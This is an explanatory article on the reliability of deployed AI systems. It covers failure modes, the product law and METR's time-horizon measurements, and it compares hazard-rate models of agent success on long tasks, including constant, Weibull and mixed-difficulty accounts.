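# Failure modes and the reliability of complex deployed AI systems

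## What a failure mode is, and what it means for every part to have to work

Reliability engineering studies how often technical systems fail, how they fail, and what reduces failures. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) dates the field to the years just after the First World War, when engineers compared aeroplanes with one, two and four engines by accidents per flight hour. The methods later spread to missiles, spacecraft, nuclear power plants and offshore oil, and engineers now apply them to artificial intelligence.

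An AI system in everyday use includes a model, which is a trained program that turns an input into a prediction, a text or a decision. The model depends on data that other software fetches, tools it can operate, permissions that limit what it may do, and often people who check its work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore consider the reliability of the whole system, since a changed tool or an overly broad permission can make it unreliable even if the model is capable. With so many parts, the system can fail in many ways. Some systems work only if every part works, while others can keep working when a part fails, and this difference determines how good each part has to be.

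### Faults, failures and failure modes

A *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what its makers intended, or does something it must not do. A *fault* is a defect or condition that can cause a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds a step between fault and failure called an *error*, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not affect its external behavior.

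Suppose a shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, but nobody updates the document that its refund software reads. The outdated document is a fault, which stays dormant as long as every customer asks within 30 days. When a customer asks after 40 days, the software marks the request as too late, which is an error. The system fails if the refusal reaches the customer, but not if an employee sees it first and overturns it. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. Counting errors therefore overstates the number of failures, while counting faults can overstate or understate it, because one outdated document may cause no failures or hundreds.

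A *failure mode* is a kind of failure, grouped by how it happens. One customer gets no refund because of the stale document, and another gets none because the software misidentified her as an impostor. Both see the same refusal, but the two refusals have different causes and need different repairs, so they belong to different modes. Avižienis and colleagues instead use the term for the form a deviation from correct service takes, which would put both refusals in a single mode, and they classify the causes separately. They sort faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether the fault arose in development or in use. The eight viewpoints would allow 256 combinations, of which they identified 31 as likely. The number of failure modes a system has therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides them.

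A *component* is a part of the deployed system that can fail. Each component is itself a system with its own parts, and the analyst stops dividing where the inner structure no longer matters for the purpose of the analysis. For example, a shop that uses a payment service treats it as one component, while the bank that runs the service treats it as several hundred.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

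*Reliability* is the probability that a system does its job for a stated period or task under stated conditions. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a worked example in which about 30% of car fuel pumps that run 800 hours a year fail within five years. The 30% figure applies only to that period and intensity of use. For software that handles requests, the natural unit for measuring reliability is one request.

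Pan and colleagues picture the requirements for a reliability claim as a triangle: a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use (the "operational envelope") and evidence. A bare figure such as "98% reliable" leaves out most of these.

The choice of definition alone can greatly change a system's reliability figure. Suppose a refund system receives 10,000 requests, settles 9,300 correctly, passes 500 doubtful ones to an employee and gets 200 wrong. A company that bought the system to handle refunds without staff would put its reliability at 93%. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person, so by their definition the figure could be as high as 98%. They are stricter about correct answers, counting one that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning. NIST leaves the choice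 of definition to the reliability engineer and the customer.

The definition of success affects what counts as a failure. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, one of the incidents Pan and colleagues cite, the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. If the definition required only a reply, that conversation would have counted as a success.

The conditions of use cover who the users are, what they send, which tools the system can rely on and whether anyone is trying to trick it. If a system's 98% was measured on short requests in English, its figure for long complaints in Portuguese has not been established. Results from an old configuration may also no longer be valid, so Pan and colleagues hold that whoever changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow must document the change and retest the affected parts. This seldom matters for a fuel pump, whose design stays fixed for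 years, but the instructions given to a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can change in an afternoon.

### A refund agent with eight components

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through other software. A hypothetical example is a customer-service agent that issues refunds and is built from ordinary parts.

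| Component | What it does | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request routing | Recognises a refund request and sends it to the agent | Sends the request to the complaints queue |
| Policy retrieval | Fetches the refund rules that apply | Fetches last year's rules |
| Identity check | Confirms that the person placed the order | Rejects a genuine customer |
| The model's plan | Settles whether a refund is due, and how much | Refunds the whole order for one faulty item |
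| Tool call | Turns the plan into a command to the payment software | Puts the order number in the amount field |
| Payment service | Moves the money | Times out |
| Reply | Tells the customer what happened | Announces a refund that the bank declined |
| Logging | Records the case for later checks | Loses the record |

Some failures do not fit in such a table. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and a wrong action follows, although no component appears to have failed in isolation. The refund agent can go wrong in the same way on the day after the shop changes its rules, if retrieval works as built but returns the old rules and the model applies them faithfully. A calculation that starts from components will leave out such a failure unless it assigns the failure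 to one of them or gives the connection between them its own line.

### The Anna Karenina principle

Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* opens with "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." Aristotle had already written in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that one can fail in many ways and succeed in only one. Jared Diamond turned Tolstoy's sentence into a principle in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), using it to explain why people have domesticated so few large animals.

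John Lienhard summarises the argument in the University of Houston's *Domesticating Animals*. A species can be domesticated only if it meets all six conditions: it must eat food that its keepers can afford, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a tolerable temper, not panic, and live in a social order in which a human can take the top place. Vicuñas fail because they will not breed in captivity, zebras because they turn mean, and deer because they bolt. People domesticated thirteen of some 72 large candidate species in Europe and Asia.

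A Berkeley group applied Tolstoy's sentence to AI in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together. The paper opens with the original sentence and the group's own version: "Successful systems all work alike; each failing system has its own problems."

These versions do not all make the same claim. Tolstoy's sentence, read literally, is about the variety among unhappy families. Diamond adds a stronger claim, that lacking any single condition is enough to make the attempt fail. The Berkeley epigraph is again about variety, but it also suggests that successes resemble one another. A catalogue of failures does not test that, and the group does not claim that its catalogue is complete. The two claims here need separate names. The *many-kinds* claim is that a system can fail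 in many distinct ways. The *one-is-enough* claim is that any one of those failures makes the whole system fail.

A system can have many failure modes without needing every part to work, or need every part to work but have only one failure mode. Suppose the shop keeps its refund rules on three servers and the agent reads from whichever one answers. The first server can run out of disk space, the second can lose its network connection, and the third can reject the agent's password. None of these three failures alone stops the agent from reading the rules. Now suppose a message has to pass through eight identical relays, which can fail only by timing out. One timeout at any relay loses the message.

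The refund agent can fail in many ways, as the table shows even with only one entry per component. It is less clear that any one of these failures is enough to make the whole system fail. If the payment service times out and nothing retries, the customer doesn't get her money and the request has failed. If logging loses the record, the customer still gets her refund, but an auditor who needs a trail for every payment would call that a failure. So whether one failure is enough depends on how failure is defined as well as on how the components are connected. Avižienis and colleagues also describe partial failures, in which a system loses some of its functions but still offers the rest.

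### The product law

Engineers use the term *series system* for a system that works only if every component works, by analogy with an electrical circuit in which one break stops the current. If the refund agent is a series system, its reliability follows from the reliabilities of its parts.

Write r1 for the probability that routing does its job on a given request, r2 for the probability that retrieval does, and so on. The probability that both work is r1 multiplied by the probability that retrieval works *on those requests that routing handled correctly*. If success in routing carries no information about success in retrieval, that last probability is simply r2, and the two together work with probability r1 × r2. The identity check brings in a third factor by the same reasoning, and n components give

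R = r1 × r2 × ... × rn

where R is the reliability of the whole system. This is the product law, or Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. Where all components are equally reliable it shortens to R = rⁿ.

In Høyland and Rausand's story of the law's origin, the first ten V-1 missiles all failed despite attempts to provide high-quality parts, either exploding on the launching pad or coming down too early in the English Channel. The builders then called in Lusser, who derived the law. The story should be treated with caution, because it attributes the V-1 to Wernher von Braun's group, which built the V-2, and the account of the ten failures comes from reports made after the war. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* contains a plainer account, in which Lusser worked on the V-1 testing programme at Peenemünde and later wrote on reliability for the US Army at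 Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. But the problem the story describes was real. Høyland and Rausand note that products with many parts often did not work at the time, even though each part was of high quality.

Suppose each of the refund agent's eight components works on 99% of requests. Then R = 0.99⁸ = 0.923, so the agent succeeds on 92.3% of requests and fails on about 770 in every 10,000. A version with twenty components of the same quality succeeds on 81.8% and fails on about 1,820 in every 10,000. In either version, someone checking a single component would see it fail on only 1% of requests.

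Diamond's animals fit the same arithmetic surprisingly well. If three-quarters of the species met each of the six conditions, and the conditions were independent, then 0.75⁶, or 17.8%, would meet all six, which is about thirteen of the 72 species. The match is only an illustration, because the real proportions surely vary between conditions and the conditions may well be linked. For example, an animal that panics easily may also breed badly in a pen.

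Describing the same system as more components doesn't change its reliability. If the shop's engineers split the payment service into a fraud filter and a bank transfer in their description, the reliabilities of those two must multiply to the 99% that the service had before, so the system's overall reliability stays the same. Adding a new part that the request has to get through, such as an extra approval step that also works 99% of the time, does lower it.

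NIST attaches three conditions to the law: the components must fail independently of one another, at least until the first failure; the first failure must bring down the system; and the analyst must know the probability that each component will have failed by any given time. The second condition restates, in engineering terms, the claim that one failure is enough. The opposite is a parallel system, like the three servers with the refund rules, which fails only when all its components have failed.

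Independence is the condition that AI systems most easily violate. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities in systems with several agents unless evidence supports doing so. If the same 1% of requests caused all eight components of the refund agent to fail, the agent would succeed on 99% of requests, not the 92.3% obtained by multiplying.

### Why removing one failure mode often changes little

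Failure modes combine the same way components do. In NIST's "competing risk" model, the possible causes of failure develop independently, and the first to develop fully causes the failure. The probability of escaping all of them is therefore the product of the probabilities of escaping each.

For rates, the product becomes a sum. The *hazard* is the rate of failing at a given point among runs that have not yet failed. If R(t) is the probability of lasting until time t without failure, the hazard is h(t) = −d/dt ln R(t), the speed at which the logarithm of R(t) falls. With k independent modes, R(t) is the product R1(t) × R2(t) × ... × Rk(t). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

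h(t) = h1(t) + h2(t) + ... + hk(t).

This holds whether the individual rates are constant or change over time. However, NIST restricts the formula to first failures, and a refund agent keeps running after it mishandles a request. The clean way to apply the formula is to treat each request as a new run that ends at its first failure.

Adding the components' failure probabilities per request gives only an approximate failure probability for the whole system. If eight components run on every request and each fails 1% of the time, 10,000 requests produce 800 component failures but only about 773 failed requests, because some requests have two or more component failures. When failures are rare, this overlap is small enough to ignore.

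Suppose the refund agent has ten failure modes, and each causes 5 failures in every 10,000 requests. Together they cause about 50. If an engineer completely removes one mode, the total falls to about 45. The agent then fails about once in 222 requests instead of once in 200, a difference the shop might not notice. To halve the failures, the engineer has to remove five modes.

Repairing the largest failure mode helps least when all the modes are the same size. If one mode spoiled 41 requests in 10,000 and the other nine spoiled one each, the total would again be 50, but removing the largest would cut it to 9. Each further repair would then save only one request in 10,000.

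## How success falls as tasks get longer

The product law applies to the steps of a task as well as to the components of a system. An AI agent that repairs a program reads the request, finds the right file, changes it, runs a test and changes the file again. If every step has to go right, the task is a series system. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about half of 69-step tasks and about 5% of 300-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it would complete about half of 693-step tasks, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step would let it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

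Real agents may not behave like this, because they can notice a mistake and go back, and their steps are hardly independent. Testing this requires tasks of many lengths and a unit of length. The best-known measurements use the time a skilled person would need to do the task. Counting steps doesn't work because one agent may use four commands where another uses forty.

### Measuring tasks in human time

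METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

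METR's suite began with 170 tasks and later grew to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each one. To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

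Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR plots the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of task length and fits a straight line. Written as a probability, that line is the *log-logistic* curve

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope b sets how steeply success falls. With b = 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

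Horizons have grown very fast. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues put that of o3, a leading model of 2025, at around 110 minutes. METR (2026) remarked in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and from May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On these tasks, the public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

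The human task times behind these estimates are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### A constant chance of failing

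What kind of failure would produce such a curve? The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), tried the simplest candidate, a hazard that stays the same throughout the task. An agent that has got through the first hour is then exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as an agent that has just started. Half of the attempts survive to length h, half of those survive to 2h, and so on:

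S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the 50% horizon can be treated as the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half of the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice.

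Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that models fail at long tasks because these consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The subtasks need not be equal or even clearly separate. Under a constant hazard, the chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task, as six tasks of ten minutes, or as one of 20 minutes and forty of one minute. METR would not call 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could share them out, but under a constant hazard the chance of getting them all right is the same as the chance of completing a single 1,000-hour task.

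The evidence for the model was reasonable but thin. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference within the noise. He judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. He also inferred that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This is in some tension with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, although agents could well have been getting better at recovering from mistakes while still being bad at it.

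The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half of the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting a failed subtask, or that the curve may mix people of different ability. He added that mixing easy and hard tasks could bend an agent's curve in the same way.

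### A curve that falls more slowly

Gus Hamilton tested the constant hazard in January 2026 by fitting a more general curve, the *Weibull* curve, to METR's data:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^c)

The number c is the shape. If c is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If c is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if c is above 1, it rises. At a shape of 0.6, for instance, the hazard ten hours into a task would be about 40% of the hazard one hour in. An agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon, compared with 25% under Ord's formula, but its success rate on tasks shorter than its horizon would be lower than Ord's formula gives.

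In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reported that Hamilton's estimates of the shape parameter were below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin, and mostly near 0.6. For humans, it was about 0.37. Adding a parameter to a curve never worsens its fit, so Ord gave little weight to the better fit alone, but the agreement across all the models persuaded him that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

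Figures from a different set of tasks support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If the hazard were constant, the second rate should be near the square of the first, or 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would put the second near 5%. A Weibull curve would need a shape parameter of about 0.45 to match either pair. These comparisons between broad bands of length are rough, but the drop is clearly too small for all tasks to share the same constant hazard.

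OpenAI's success rates varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Differences like these can produce the same slow decline even if the hazard stays constant during each task. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that the hazard falls as an agent works. If the hazard did fall, perhaps because an agent that has survived the first hours has understood the problem, the early steps of a long task would deserve most of the checking.

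### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proved a point that Ord had raised only as a passing caveat. METR measures each task at only one length. It doesn't measure the first hour of a ten-hour task separately from the rest, so its curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's hazard is constant throughout each task, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

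| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Square of the average one row up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 50.0% | 72.9% | |
| 2 hours | 91.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% | 53.1% |
| 4 hours | 84.1% | 6.3% | 45.2% | 34.0% |
| 8 hours | 70.7% | 0.4% | 35.6% | 20.4% |
| 16 hours | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 12.6% |

In the example, average success falls much more slowly than it would if every task had the same constant hazard. This is because the agent soon stops completing any hard tasks as length increases, so nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. An analyst who saw only the averages would infer that the hazard declines during a task, although it doesn't decline in any of them. Demographers have known this effect since the 1970s and call the hidden differences between individuals *frailty*. A population's death rate can level off with age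 because the frail die first, even if every individual's risk keeps rising.

Zhao's theorem covers tasks whose hazards follow Weibull curves with the same shape w but differ in how high they are. Such tasks can produce a log-logistic curve of slope b if and only if w is at least b, and a fitted Weibull curve of shape c if and only if w is at least c. Hamilton's 0.6 is thus a lower bound on w. It is compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (w = 0.8), stays constant (w = 1) or rises steeply (w = 2), and more data of the same kind would not narrow the choice. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and very unequal difficulty, the fitted Weibull curve had a shape of 0.53.

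The argument removes the main reason to think that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but it does not restore Ord's original model. His half-life for an agent assumed the same hazard rate for every task in the suite. The weaker claim that each task has its own constant hazard rate could still be true, and so could the model of a task as a chain of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the task.

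### What repeated attempts add

An agent can attempt the same task repeatedly under identical conditions. Evaluators summarise these attempts with *pass^k*, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent had the same probability p of succeeding at every task, and the attempts were independent, pass^k would equal p^k.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes a result from a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) of 25%. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be less than 2%. The agent must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and much weaker on the rest.

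Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's data. In 83% of run sets, meaning all attempts by one agent at one task, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If attempts were independent and the odds of success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, the share would have been about 60%, since many tasks are far too short or far too long for a given agent to leave much doubt. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By comparison, six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only 3% of the time. A 50% success rate therefore mostly means that the agent can do about half of the tasks, and to a smaller degree reflects luck that varies between attempts.

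Zhao uses this agreement between attempts to recover information the horizon curve doesn't show. In the table above, the chance that two attempts at a four-hour task both succeed is 70.7% for an easy task (84.1% squared) and 0.4% for a hard one, or 35.6% on average. One attempt at an eight-hour task has the same average chance of success because, with a constant hazard, doubling a task's length exposes the agent to the same total hazard as attempting the original task twice. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

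If the hazard rises during a task, the later hours are more dangerous, and one attempt reaches the doubled total before the task is twice as long. If the hazard falls, the task has to be more than twice as long. The distance between the curve for one attempt and the curve for two therefore reveals the direction of the hazard. In Zhao's model, where w is the shape within each task,

pass^k(t) = S(k^(1/w) × t)

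For two attempts the stretch is 2 if w = 1, about 1.4 if w = 2, and 4 if w = 0.5.

The same formula applies to four attempts. Merlet Echavarría, whose 2026 preprint Zhao discusses, used METR's runs to compute the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four attempts. Averaged over the models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon in METR's first data release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. A constant hazard within tasks would make it 4 times shorter. The observed ratios correspond to a w of about 1.6, which would mean a rising hazard, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves seemed to suggest. Merlet Echavarría makes no claim about hazards and treats the ratio as a gap in reliability. That reading is more useful to someone who needs consistent results. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would have an even chance of succeeding all four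 times only on tasks of a little over four hours.

### How far the reanalysis of METR's runs can be trusted

Inferring a rising hazard from agreement between attempts requires several assumptions, which Zhao acknowledges the data cannot verify. Attempts at the same task must be independent of one another, apart from sharing the task. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. METR must not have rerun tasks in a pattern that ties difficulty to length. The curve for single attempts must be log-logistic. Finally, claims about what happens within a task make sense only if a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

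Some violations would bias the answer in a known direction. If attempts that METR launched together shared a faulty server, their outcomes would match more often than the task's difficulty alone would explain, and the hazard would appear to rise when it doesn't. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of attempts from different batches, where a gap of at least an hour between start times marked a new batch. Random errors in the human times, by contrast, make a rising hazard harder to detect.

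Zhao estimated 1/w for each model in both data releases, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs. A value above 1 would mean a falling hazard. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1 in any analysis that Zhao counts as evidence, but this alone does not rule out a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the first release, the intervals from separate batches all lay below 1 (for GPT-5, between 0.12 and 0.54). Under the listed assumptions, these intervals are evidence against a constant or falling hazard.

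The results from the second release are more mixed. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1. Five of the models allowed a comparison across batches, and three of those had intervals below 1 in that comparison. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models had an interval below 1. METR knows the lengths of those tasks best, so this result weakens the case for a rising hazard, although using fewer tasks also widens the intervals.

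Even a solid estimate of w above 1 would have two possible explanations. Mistakes may accumulate as an agent works, so the risk of failure grows. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start, without the later hours being any riskier than the earlier ones. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter would have to observe the same task at several lengths, for instance by stopping it at successive points and running each version repeatedly.

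### Following an agent step by step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2026) came close to such an experiment by using a very simple task. The researchers gave language models a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the researchers could lengthen it without making any single step harder.

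Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models had perfect accuracy on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the turns went by, which the simple product law does not allow for. Either the growing length of the text or the model's own earlier errors could explain this fall. To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model continues in the manner of the text before it, including its own mistakes. Larger models still showed the effect, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not.

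Self-conditioning would hardly matter in a strict series system, because the first mistake already fails the task. It matters when an agent can still repair the mistake, because the error raises the risk of further mistakes at every step until the agent finds it. The experiment supports the idea that mistakes compound, but keeping a running total is very different from a day of programming. Given the result for reasoning models, the effect can't be assumed in current agents without testing.

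Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks closer to real use, covering software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 in each combination of subject and length. The four length bands ranged from tasks that take a person under five minutes to tasks that take over two hours. Ten openly available models attempted every task three times under each of two *scaffolds* (software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools), producing 23,392 completed attempts. Each task had three to six weighted subtasks, so an agent could earn partial credit.

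In software engineering, the average credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A single failure rate per minute of human time therefore cannot describe both. A person needs far longer to reconcile five documents than one, but an agent may need only a few more commands, so human time is probably a poor measure of how many chances the agent has to fail in that kind of work. For this reason, Khanal and colleagues separately estimated the number of tool calls per task.

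They also tested whether pass^k equals p^k and found that it differs systematically. They describe reliability as falling more than proportionally as tasks become more complex. Their longer tasks are different tasks, however, so Zhao's objection applies here too. Some of the long attempts ended in what they call a meltdown, where the agent loses track of what it is doing and starts calling tools in no sensible order. The meltdown rate reached 19% and was highest among the strongest models, which attempted more ambitious plans. The second scaffold, which gave the agents a memory of earlier events, did not improve performance on the long tasks for any of the ten models.

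### From a 27-hour horizon to 99% reliability

Few people would hand over work to an agent that fails half the time, so the length of task an agent completes with 99% probability is a more practical figure. METR doesn't publish that figure, so anyone who wants it has to extrapolate from the 50% horizon, and the result depends heavily on the curve they assume for how success falls with task length.

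The 50% time horizon h for November 2026 is 27 hours, or 1,620 minutes. The task length t at which success is 99% depends on the assumed curve. Under a constant hazard, 2^(−t/h) = 0.99 gives t/h = 0.0145, so t is 23 minutes. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, 99% success means odds of 99 to 1, so t/h = 99^(−1/0.8) = 0.0032 and t is 5 minutes. On a Weibull curve of shape 0.6, t/h = 0.0145^(1/0.6) = 0.00086, so t is less than a minute and a half.

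| Required success | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |

At 80% success, the log-logistic and Weibull curves give nearly the same horizon, and it would take a great many tasks to tell them apart. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better. Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull as more plausible in advance, and noted that its 99% horizon in Hamilton's fits was only a twentieth of the log-logistic one. That gap is wider than the one in the table because the fitted slopes differ from model to model. Zhao's fits for the ten strongest models in METR's second release gave slopes from about 0.6 to 1.0.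 That difference in slope alone would move the log-logistic 99% horizon for a 27-hour agent from under one minute to about 17 minutes.

The extrapolation also reaches into the range where task length is the weakest predictor of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while it rises almost steadily elsewhere. Two of the three 99% estimates fall within that range. METR's new tasks may not follow the same pattern, but a curve fitted mainly to tasks that take many hours would not reveal it if they did.

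Measuring the 99% horizon directly would be hard too. METR explains that this would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on one in fifty short tasks, even a perfect agent scores 98%.

The horizons' growth rate is easier to predict than their length. If developers lower the hazard by the same factor at every point of a task, all the horizons grow by that factor, whichever curve is right. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times at 50% and 80%. If the horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours after about 22 months under a constant hazard, 30 months on the log-logistic curve and 37 months on the Weibull.

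These figures are all averages over a suite of mixed tasks. A shop whose agent handles refunds has one kind of task, which might take an employee three minutes. In most of METR's sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed, so the shop's agent may well get a given type of refund right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. The shop would learn more from running its own refund cases repeatedly than from any of the three curves.

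## When one failure does not sink the system, and when several parts fail together

The product law and Ord's half-life both assume that one failure is enough to ruin the outcome. Researchers who study accidents in hospitals, aircraft and power stations start from the observation that these systems usually work despite many failures within them.

### Systems that run with parts broken

The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a hospital or a power grid always contains many flaws at once. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to tell in advance which of them could contribute to an accident. The system keeps working because it has spare parts and its staff work around the defects. On this view, a catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine, and safety devices or people stop most of the sequences that could lead to one.

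In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, pilots, surgeons and written procedures are slices, and each has holes that open, close and move. Harm normally follows only when the holes in many slices line up. Reason traces the holes to two sources. *Active failures* are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. *Latent conditions*, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure, come from designers and managers and can lie dormant for years, like the refund document that nobody updated.

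Suppose the refund agent plans a wrong payment on 1% of requests, and an employee and a limit in the payment software each catch 90% of those. If the two checks miss cases independently, one request in 10,000 ends in a wrong payment. Counting every wrong plan as a system failure would overstate the failure rate a hundredfold.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, gives some evidence that disasters need several conditions at once. The gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. A catastrophe of this kind needs a large volume of poison, the right wind, and people living nearby who get no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential but lacked one or more of the other conditions.

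However, Cook's rule that a single failure is never enough is too strong. It concerns catastrophes in heavily defended systems, but an ordinary failure can have one cause, as when a customer doesn't get her refund because the payment service timed out. Some large accidents don't fit the rule either. Perrow writes that in a dam, one component may fail and cause others to fail. The evidence from accident investigations is also weaker than it looks. Investigators nearly always find several flaws, but if Cook is right that several flaws are always present, finding them doesn't show that each one was necessary for the accident. Perrow complains that nobody examines the plants that had the same flaws and no accident.

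### Accidents in which every part works

Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over half of the reactor core melted. He counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own. Together, the four produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

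Perrow thinks such accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

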